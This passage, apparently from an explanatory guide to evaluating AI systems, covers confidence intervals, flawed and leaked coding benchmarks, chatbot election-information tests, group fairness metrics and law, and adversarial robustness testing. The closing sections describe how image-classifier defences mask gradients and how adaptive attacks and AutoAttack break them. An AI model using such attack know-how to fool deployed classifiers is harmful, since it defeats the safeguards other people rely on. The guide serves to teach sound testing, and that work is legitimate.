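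Repeated attempts at the same item are also not independent, and treating them as if they were makes confidence intervals too narrow. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes a test in which each model attempted 15 tasks five times. Intervals that allowed for the repetition were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that treated the 75 attempts as independent. Testers who don't want to write their own code can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that takes a table of item-by-item results and returns intervals and significance tests.

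### The rule of three

If a system passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It works because a system with failure rate p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The standard error formula is misleading here because it gives zero, as if the tester could be certain that the system will never fail.

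Suppose the bank's debt-advice chatbot gives no harmful advice in 300 test conversations. Its failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 harmful conversations in a year with 100,000 customers. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the test questions would have to resemble what customers really ask.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

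Anyone who puts an interval around a score has to decide what the score describes. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. If the loan program always gives the same answer to the same form, its accuracy on those 2,000 applicants is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. The bank cares about the program's accuracy on other applicants like them, which the interval of 78.2% to 81.8% estimates.

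Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so even their benchmark accuracy is uncertain. Keller and colleagues tested 22 of them on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, regressions that here estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on new questions) than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who sees the benchmark difference may pay more for a model that is no better on new questions.

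Unlike an average, the method also separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. Models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their repeated answers were more consistent, but their success varied more from question to question. Users therefore have more reason to repeat a question about a logical argument than one about a table.

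### Wrong reference answers, leaked answers and saturated tests

A confidence interval accounts only for the random error from sampling test questions. If the reference answers are wrong, a bigger test gives a narrower interval around an incorrect score.

SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen to a carefully made benchmark. It consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its code passes automatic tests. Three experts checked each problem before the benchmark came out in 2024. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected working code, for example because it didn't use a function name that the problem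 never mentioned.

Those flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the benchmark was close to saturated, meaning the best models scored too near its ceiling for it to distinguish between them.

Some of the scores also came from models that had seen answers during training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. This may have been unintentional, since the problems and their solutions are public and developers train on public code. Either way, an improvement in the score may reflect memory rather than skill.

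OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, at least ten points of that top score came from broken tasks, possibly because some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete work. Human reviewers found more broken tasks than the automated review did (249 against 200) and flagged lax tests more than twice as often. OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, but it had little to gain from finding fault with one it had publicly recommended.

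Wrong reference answers can also change which model appears to be best, according to earlier research that *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites. Rechecking every item takes a lot of work, but a program can pick out the suspicious ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) does this with a statistical method that infers the quality of items from the pattern of models' answers. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. A person still has to decide what the right label is, or whether there is one.

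NIST tests face recognition on hidden data, which also protects against leaked answers. In July 2026, the agency launched a programme that does the same for leading AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. However, keeping test data secret doesn't correct wrong labels, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find.

### When use differs from the test

A test with correct and secret answers can still examine the wrong product, or the right product in the wrong conditions. An attacker can push accuracy far below its ordinary level, so testers measure adversarial accuracy separately. Products also change. While States United's *AI and Elections* was studying how AI answers voters' questions, Google's AI began replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, so a score from January would be weak evidence of what voters saw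 in March.

The language of the questions can matter just as much. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search before the November midterms. When voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

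In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and polling days, were inaccurate or out of date. Claude was wrong in one of three of these answers, Copilot in one of four and ChatGPT in one of ten. Gardner's announcement gives no confidence interval for the overall 13.9%. If that figure came from 300 independent answers, the interval would run from about 10% to 18%. It would be wider if many answers concerned the same rule in the same state.

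NPR reported the results on 2 November. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies, which mostly concern how testing differs from ordinary use. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through an API, the interface that software developers use. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the study, said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. If so, the October figure may already be out of date. OpenAI's reply was about a separate test, in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. OpenAI said that test was unrepresentative of how people use ChatGPT.

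A Meta spokesperson made the same argument about APIs in 2024, dismissing the election test in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* as "meaningless". The objection is fair in principle, but testers can check it by asking the same questions with and without the API. Publishing that comparison would settle the matter better than a statement from either side.

### Where accuracy needs a person

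A program can check a registration deadline against an official list, once someone has confirmed that the list is current. But many questions that voters ask have no single correct answer. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed whether six models' answers were clear, complete and up to date. An answer to "How do I vote by mail?" could leave out the witness signature that one state requires, even if every sentence in it is true. Someone who knows the rules has to decide whether the omission makes the answer wrong.

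Accuracy counts every error the same, so people also have to judge how serious each one is. In the seven-chatbot test, 13.9% of the voting answers contained an error, including 5.9% that could have misled someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The direction of a mistake can matter more than its size. A deadline that is a week too early makes a voter hurry, while one that is a day too late can stop them from voting. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

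Testers must also decide how to count refusals. Suppose a chatbot answers 68 of 100 questions about voting, 60 of them correctly, and refuses the other 32. Its accuracy is 88% if testers leave out the refusals and 60% if they count them as failures. Refusing to give a registration deadline is better than inventing one, but it still leaves the voter without the date.

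## Measuring fairness between groups

Group fairness metrics differ mainly in which people they compare. The loan program has a 12-point gap in approval rates among all applicants and none among those who would repay. Among the people it approves, those in group B are less likely to repay.

### The main group metrics

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the program approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and A and B are the groups. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is therefore the probability that the program approves an applicant in group A who would repay.

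- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). Both groups have the same approval rate. Testers report either the difference between the two rates or their ratio, with the lower rate on top.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B). Creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups, so recall is equal.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B) for y = 0 and y = 1. This adds the condition that applicants who would not repay also have the same chance of approval.
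- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, so precision is equal.
- Calibration by group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s for every score s. The program's scores are calibrated in each group separately.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 560 / 1,000 = 56% | 440 / 1,000 = 44% | Demographic parity fails (difference 12 points, ratio 0.786) |
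| Approved, among those who would repay | 480 / 600 = 80% | 320 / 400 = 80% | Equal opportunity holds |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 80 / 400 = 20% | 120 / 600 = 20% | With the row above, equalized odds holds |
| Would repay, among those approved | 480 / 560 = 85.7% | 320 / 440 = 72.7% | Predictive parity fails (difference 13 points) |

The bank cannot check calibration from these counts, because they include the program's yes-or-no answers but not its scores. Calibrated scores would not guarantee predictive parity either. If most approved applicants in group A score 95% and most in group B score just above the cut-off, group A will repay more often even though every score is correct.

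These figures need confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the difference in approval rates runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester calculates the interval for the ratio using its logarithm, which has a standard error of √((1 − a) / (a × n) + (1 − b) / (b × m)), where a and b are the two approval rates and n and m are the group sizes. Here the standard error is 0.045, which gives an interval for the ratio of 0.72 to 0.86. The test therefore shows that the approval rates differ, but not whether the ratio is below the common threshold of 0.8. If the ratio stayed at 0.786, the bank would need about 24,000 applicants in each group to show that it is below 0.8.

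### Why the metrics conflict

The bank might hope to fix the program so that it satisfies every definition at once. That is impossible in almost all realistic cases, because the groups have different base rates. In group A, 60% of applicants would repay, and in group B, 40% would. The proof needs only a little arithmetic:

1. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. If the program approves a share t of those who would repay, it makes p × t × N good loans.
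2. If it approves a share f of those who would not repay, it makes (1 − p) × f × N bad loans.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of good loans for each bad one: p / (1 − p) × t / f.
4. Under equalized odds, t and f are the same in both groups, so t / f is too. If p differs, the number of good loans per bad loan must also differ, and so must precision.

In the example, t / f is 80 / 20 = 4. Group A has 1.5 × 4 = 6 good loans for each bad one, so its precision is 6/7, or 85.7%. Group B has 0.67 × 4 = 2.67 good loans for each bad one, so its precision is 72.7%.

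The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the program never approves anyone who would default, since precision is then 100% in both groups. It also disappears if the program never approves anyone who would repay, but such a program would be useless to a bank.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would not. Then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation holds for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the program predicts perfectly.

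Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both sets of figures were largely right. Recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants, so a program with similar precision in both groups was bound to have unequal error rates unless it was nearly perfect.

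A bank that equalises one metric can make the others much worse. The table shows what might happen if the bank moved only group B's cut-off. Group A's approval rate, recall and precision stay at 56%, 80% and 85.7%.

| What the bank makes equal | Group B applicants approved | Creditworthy group B applicants approved | Approved group B applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates (the current program) | 44% | 80% | 72.7% |
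| Precision (stricter cut-off) | 21% | 45% | 85.7% |
| Approval rates (looser cut-off) | 56% | 92% | 65.7% |

Under the stricter cut-off, the bank turns away 220 creditworthy people in group B instead of 80. Under the looser one, it lends to 192 people who will default instead of 120. If the groups are races or sexes, US lending law would also generally forbid separate cut-offs, so the bank would have to look for better data or a different model.

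### When each definition fits

Demographic parity makes most sense when the outcome records are unreliable or when there is no good reason for the groups to differ. An employer who advertises a job online may want men and women to see the advert equally often, regardless of who applied in the past. The metric doesn't use outcomes, so the bank can calculate it on the first day, years before it knows who will repay. But a bank can meet it by approving people at random, as in the earlier quick fix, and this harms most of the people it approves.

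People who defend equal error rates argue that someone who would repay should not have a worse chance of a loan because other members of their group would default. This argument is strong when the outcome records are sound and a mistake seriously harms the person it affects. Equal opportunity is enough if only wrongful rejections matter much. Since a bad loan can also ruin a borrower, the bank has reason to check both error rates covered by equalized odds. Even if equalized odds were satisfied, approved borrowers in group B would default nearly twice as often as those in group A (27% against 14%). The bank could also satisfy equalized odds by making its predictions for one group worse, which would help nobody.

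Calibration matters most when a person combines the score with other information. If a score of "30% risk" meant 20% for women and 40% for men, a doctor relying on it would overtreat women and undertreat men. But calibrated scores may not separate safe borrowers from risky ones. If the loan program gave everyone in group B the group's average chance of repaying, 40%, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would reject all 400 creditworthy people in the group.

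For loan screening, equal error rates look like the best main metric if the repayment records are fair. The bank should still track defaults in each group, because borrowers bear much of the cost of a bad loan.

### Counterfactual and individual fairness

A program can treat two groups equally on average and still treat a particular person badly. Two other definitions of fairness concern individuals, and each requires an assumption that must come from outside the data.

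Under counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Changing "female" to "male" on a woman's loan application doesn't fully test this, because her job, salary and years out of work might also have been different if she had been a man. The tester therefore needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. Two analysts can reach opposite verdicts on the same program if one assumes that sex influences income through discrimination and the other assumes it doesn't.

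Individual fairness requires a program to treat similar people similarly. NIST's catalogue lists it as "fairness through awareness", with the formula d(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ D(x, x′). The difference between the program's outputs for two people (d) must be no larger than the difference between the people (D). The result depends on how the tester defines D. For example, the tester has to decide whether two applicants with the same income and debts are similar if they live in different neighbourhoods.

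In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) drew together their studies of recommender systems, which suggest things such as jobs, products or scientific papers. They found that group metrics could not estimate how fairly a system treated individuals. Some fairness metrics also had mathematical faults. A few could not be calculated because they divided by zero, and others stayed close to the "fair" end of the scale however unfair the recommendations were.

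A fairness score can also mislead when its actual range is narrower than its nominal one. Rampisela and colleagues give the example of a metric that nominally runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 (unfairest) but can only produce scores between 0.3 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 is then near the worst possible result, even though it looks middling. A tester can catch this by feeding the metric a deliberately unfair set of decisions and checking whether the score is close to 1.

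### The four-fifths rule

The threshold of 0.8 comes from US employment law. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on a small number of people.

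Failing the rule has never been proof of illegal discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal employment law, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity. A ratio of approval rates is relevant only to the first step.

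The rule's federal standing has weakened in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department published an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, disagree. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions treat the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible.

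Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines themselves for review. As of early December 2026, the rescission does not appear to be final.

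Private employers can still lose a disparate-impact case. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law, and Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports that many states have been adding disparate-impact liability to their own statutes. An employer that stops calculating the ratio because of the federal changes may therefore be unprepared for a claim in state court or a private lawsuit.

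### What New York City's hiring audits have shown

New York City's Local Law 144 uses a similar ratio. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The law sets no pass mark and does not require the auditor to check for bias by age or disability, or to check whether the tool predicts good work.

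Few audits have appeared. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

Published audits are not enough to conclude that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide whether theirs qualify. An employer with a poor ratio can decide that its tool is outside the law and publish nothing. When an employer publishes no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the law or had no tool to audit. Some employers may also rely on audits that use other employers' data, so the ratios they publish may not describe their own applicants.

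Enforcement has done little to fill the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Measuring how likely unfairness is

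Audits usually report a ratio without estimating how much it would vary. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, argue that this leaves out half of what a decision-maker needs. Risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risks, defines a risk by both how bad an outcome would be and how uncertain it is. The researchers examined 21 metrics for fairness in hiring and judged that 20 measure only the severity of unfairness. The exception estimates how well a program can guess a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the other data in an application.

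That count depends on a strict test, in which the researchers accepted a metric as a measure of likelihood only if it obeyed the rules of probability. They also found that 21 of 28 sets of published results gave single figures with no confidence interval or other sign of variation, and this finding is harder to dismiss.

To show the difference this makes, Wilson and colleagues re-analysed data from an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified résumés with names associated with Black or white people. One model's selection ratio for white and Black men ranged from 0.042 to 1 depending on the job advert and the set of résumés, so its average of 0.763 gives a false impression of steady, moderate bias. The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases.

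The researchers then replaced 0.8 with 0.67, a threshold based on statistical significance, and the share of cases that counted as unfair dropped to 21%, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. They point out that 0.8 comes from legal tradition, and that there is no evidence it identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. They rate their own evidence as weak because the experiment simplified real hiring and involved no human reviewers, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often employers discriminate.

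The bank can make a similar statement about its own measured ratio of 0.786. If it starts with no view about the true ratio, the test results imply a probability of about 65% that the true ratio is below 0.8. Telling a manager that the ratio is probably below the threshold, but that this is far from certain, is more useful than reporting a "fail".

### Small and overlapping groups

The uncertainty grows quickly as groups get smaller. If the test included only 20 applicants from a third group and the program approved eight of them, the ratio to group A would be 0.71. The 95% interval would run from about 0.42 to 1.23, so the program might be heavily biased against this group or somewhat biased in its favour. One more approval would raise the ratio to just over 0.8, and the program would pass.

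Testers can respond by merging small groups, but this may hide the people who are worst off. Checking each characteristic separately can also hide them. For example, a loan program might approve 60% of men and 40% of women in one ethnic group, and 40% of men and 60% of women in another. If the four groups are the same size, men and women have equal approval rates, and so do the two ethnic groups. Yet women in the first ethnic group are only two-thirds as likely to get a loan as men in that group.

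Checking every combination of groups leaves few people in each. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and five age bands make 70 combinations, so a test of 2,000 applicants would have about 29 people in each on average. Some combinations will fall below 0.8 by chance even if the program is fair. Before the test, the bank can choose the combinations that matter most and collect extra cases for them. It can then check any surprising result on new data.

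### Missing group data

Many organisations don't know which group each person belongs to. US rules generally prevent lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex except for mortgages and a few other purposes. Analysts often guess race from surnames and addresses instead, and wrong guesses tend to make gaps between groups look smaller.

If the bank's method misclassified 20% of each group, and the mistakes were unrelated to who got a loan, the measured approval rates would be 53.6% and 46.4%. The ratio would rise from 0.786 to 0.87, and the program would pass comfortably. Less accurate guesses would make the program look fairer, so a bank should test its method on people whose group it knows and correct for the errors.

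US employers may soon collect less data as well. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers break down their workforces by sex, race and ethnicity. These reports cover staff rather than applicants, so they are not enough to audit a hiring tool. But a company can use them to see that its workforce differs from those of similar employers, and that difference may be the first reason anyone has to check the tool.

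### When the outcome records are biased

Every metric in the first table except demographic parity relies on records of who would repay. If past unfairness shaped those records, the metrics can hide it. Suppose 100 of the 600 applicants in group B who count as non-payers would have repaid at the interest rates that lenders offered group A. The program approved 20% of them, as it did the other supposed non-payers. Group B then has 500 creditworthy applicants, and the program approved 340 of them, or 68%. The bank would report that equal opportunity held exactly, although creditworthy applicants in group B were 12 percentage points less likely to get a loan than those in group A.

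In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that picked patients for extra care. It used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking calibration against costs would have shown little wrong. The researchers found the bias only because they also had data on patients' health.

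### Bias in language models

A language model may never make decisions such as approving or rejecting people, so testers often use fixed questions instead. CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark in NIST's catalogue, measures which of two sentences the model treats as more likely when the sentences differ in the group they mention. The link to harm is indirect because users never see those probabilities. Fixed questions can also measure the wrong skill, as when accuracy on a bias benchmark rises with reasoning ability.

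In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Kristian Lum and colleagues compared this kind of test with ordinary uses of language models. They measured gender bias with standard tests, then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores did not predict bias in the written material, so using them to choose the least biased model would have worked no better than picking at random. The study covered only gender and three kinds of writing, but it is a good reason to test a model on the task it will do.

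The bank could test its debt-advice chatbot by sending it real customer questions several times each, changing only the name, the dialect or a mention of the customer's background. NIST's catalogue lists this method as counterfactual fairness prompting. People can then judge whether the answers differ in ways that would leave some customers worse off. The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, even if it only compresses it to save money. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compressed an old Llama 2 model with one common method, and its fairness score fell at a moderate setting but was high again at a more extreme one.

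Sometimes, however, a model should give different groups different answers. Men and women, for example, need different advice about cervical cancer screening. Angelina Wang and colleagues make this argument in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). They used about 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when a difference between groups matters, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. A test that counts every difference as bias would still give those methods a better score.

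### What people must decide

Someone has to choose the groups before a program can compare them. In many countries the law lists groups to consider, but a system may harm people outside those groups. A loan program could work badly for anyone with irregular income, such as actors or seasonal farm workers, and no standard audit would test for that. Customer complaints and staff who handle appeals are often the best sources of ideas for other groups to compare.

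People also have to judge whether the repayment records are fair enough to use as correct answers, because no calculation on the records alone can answer that. For the bank, this means finding out how lenders treated group B when they collected the data, including the interest rates they charged and whether they gave struggling borrowers in the group the same chance to catch up as other borrowers.

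The hardest judgement is whether a gap has a good explanation. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study, a ratio of 0.8. Peter Bickel and colleagues found in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) that most of the gap disappeared when they compared men and women who applied to the same departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

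NIST's catalogue calls this kind of comparison conditional statistical parity, which requires the groups to have equal rates among people who share some relevant feature. The formula works with any feature, even one that isn't a fair reason for the gap. If the bank compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood, its 12-point gap might vanish too. That would be reassuring if neighbourhood had nothing to do with past discrimination, but not if group B lives where it does because landlords and lenders kept it out of other areas.

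## Measuring robustness with adversarial accuracy and attack success rates

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system gets right and would still get right after any change the test allows an attacker to make. Some papers call it robust accuracy.

The largest allowed change is the perturbation radius, which papers often write as ε, although it has nothing to do with privacy epsilon. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest change that makes the system misclassify input i, then for N inputs:

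adversarial accuracy at radius ε = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / N

An input that the system already gets wrong has a dᵢ of zero, so adversarial accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the bank expects some applicants to overstate their income by up to 5%. It reruns the loan program on each of the 2,000 test applications, trying every whole-dollar income from the true figure to 5% above it. At the true incomes, the program gets 1,600 applications right, including 800 correct rejections. An overstatement would win approval for 60 of those 800, and a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection, so the program's adversarial accuracy is 1,540 / 2,000, or 77%. That figure is exact for these applicants because the bank tried every allowed change.

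Testers can't try every small change to an image. Even a photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by a few levels, there are far too many combinations. Testers have to search for a change that causes an error, and they rarely know how good their search was.

### The radius and the kind of change

An adversarial accuracy of 60% means little without the radius and the way the tester measured the size of a change. There are four common measures for images:

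- ℓ∞ limits the largest change to any one colour value, so an attacker can alter the whole image slightly.
- ℓ2 limits the overall size of the change, calculated like a straight-line distance.
- ℓ1 limits the sum of all the changes.
- ℓ0 limits how many values or pixels the attacker can alter, however much each one changes.

The usual radius for small photos is 8/255 under ℓ∞. Computers store each colour value as a level from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift every value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range, which people barely notice.

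A model can resist one kind of change but not another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defended image classifiers against all four kinds. One model, trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, classified 66.5% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 8/255, but only 9.1% under an ℓ1 attack with a radius of 12. A model trained to resist ℓ1 attacks scored 35.5% under the same ℓ∞ attack and 52.0% under the same ℓ1 attack. A buyer who saw only the ℓ∞ results would pick the first model, which would be the wrong choice if real attackers changed a few pixels by a large amount.

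Testers measure robustness to accidental damage, such as blur or fog, separately from these figures. They use images with typical faults rather than searching for the worst possible fault for each image.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack proves that a system fails on an input if it finds a change to that input that fools the system. If it finds none, such a change may still exist, because the attack may have been too weak to find it. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and further testing can only lower it.

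Gradient masking is a common reason for weak attacks. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each colour value. Some defences make the gradient flat, random or misleading. The attack then fails, even though changes that fool the model still exist and another method could find them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that researchers broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference after identifying this problem. Masking can also happen by accident, since a widely used training method masks gradients at some settings.

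Two checks can reveal a faulty attack. If the tester allows very large changes, adversarial accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the image altogether. If accuracy levels off above zero, for example at 30%, the attack is broken. An attack that uses gradients should also do at least as well as one that ignores them.

Testers reduce the risk by combining attacks that fail in different ways. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. It has no settings to adjust, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing poor ones. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's creators used it to retest more than 50 defended models, adversarial accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

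But developers can adapt to a fixed test, even without meaning to, so adaptive testing uses attacks designed for the particular defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, ranks models by the lowest credible figure from either AutoAttack or an adaptive test. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and trucks, the best model scores 73.71%. Another team added a component to that model, and its AutoAttack score rose to 75.28%, which would have put it first. An adaptive attack cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original. The same component briefly seemed to give a record on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 kinds of thing. RobustBench shows that score falling from 44.78% to 42.25% under an adaptive attack, below the 42.66% for the model without the component.

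Adaptive tests take a skilled person a lot of time and can't be standardised, because each one is tailored to the defence it attacks. A report should therefore state who attacked the system, how long they spent and what they knew about it.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the radius can alter the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under worst-case changes within the radius, because the verifier may fail to prove something that is true.

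Suppose a tester has 1,000 images:

| Result | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right when unaltered | 900 | 90% |
| Still right after one attack | 600 | 60% |
| Still right after a second attack as well | 450 | 45% |
| Certified | 350 | 35% |

The true adversarial accuracy on these images is between 35% and 45%. It is uncertain because 100 images survived both attacks but have not been proven robust. A stronger attack might break some of them, and a better verifier might certify others. If the tester had stopped after one attack without trying to certify any images, the report would have given a figure of 60%, which is at least 15 points too high.

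The range from 35% to 45% applies only to these 1,000 images. Sampling error adds about three points at each end, so the range for similar images is roughly 32% to 48%.

The same results also produce several attack success rates. The two attacks together broke 450 of the 900 images that the model had got right, which is 50%. If the tester also counts the 100 images the model got wrong before any attack as successes, the rate is 55%. NIST's catalogue also lists the drop in accuracy between clean and adversarial inputs, which here is 45 points.

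A certificate can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug, and Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers. As the table suggests, an easy check is to run the attacks on the certified images too. If an attack succeeds on even one of them, the verifier or the test has an error.

The gap between the bounds can be very small. One certified model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and has a proved accuracy of 32.24%, so its true accuracy under attack lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard lists no proved accuracy for the top models, so their scores are only upper bounds.

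### Current benchmark figures

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% under attack at a radius of 8/255. That is progress from an influential 2018 defence, which scores 44.04% under attack. An ordinary undefended model gets 94.78% of unaltered images right but 0% under attack, and four published defences on the list score below 2% under attack.

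Defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, and papers often leave out the comparison with an undefended model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from the leaderboards. The last column below compares each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
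|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
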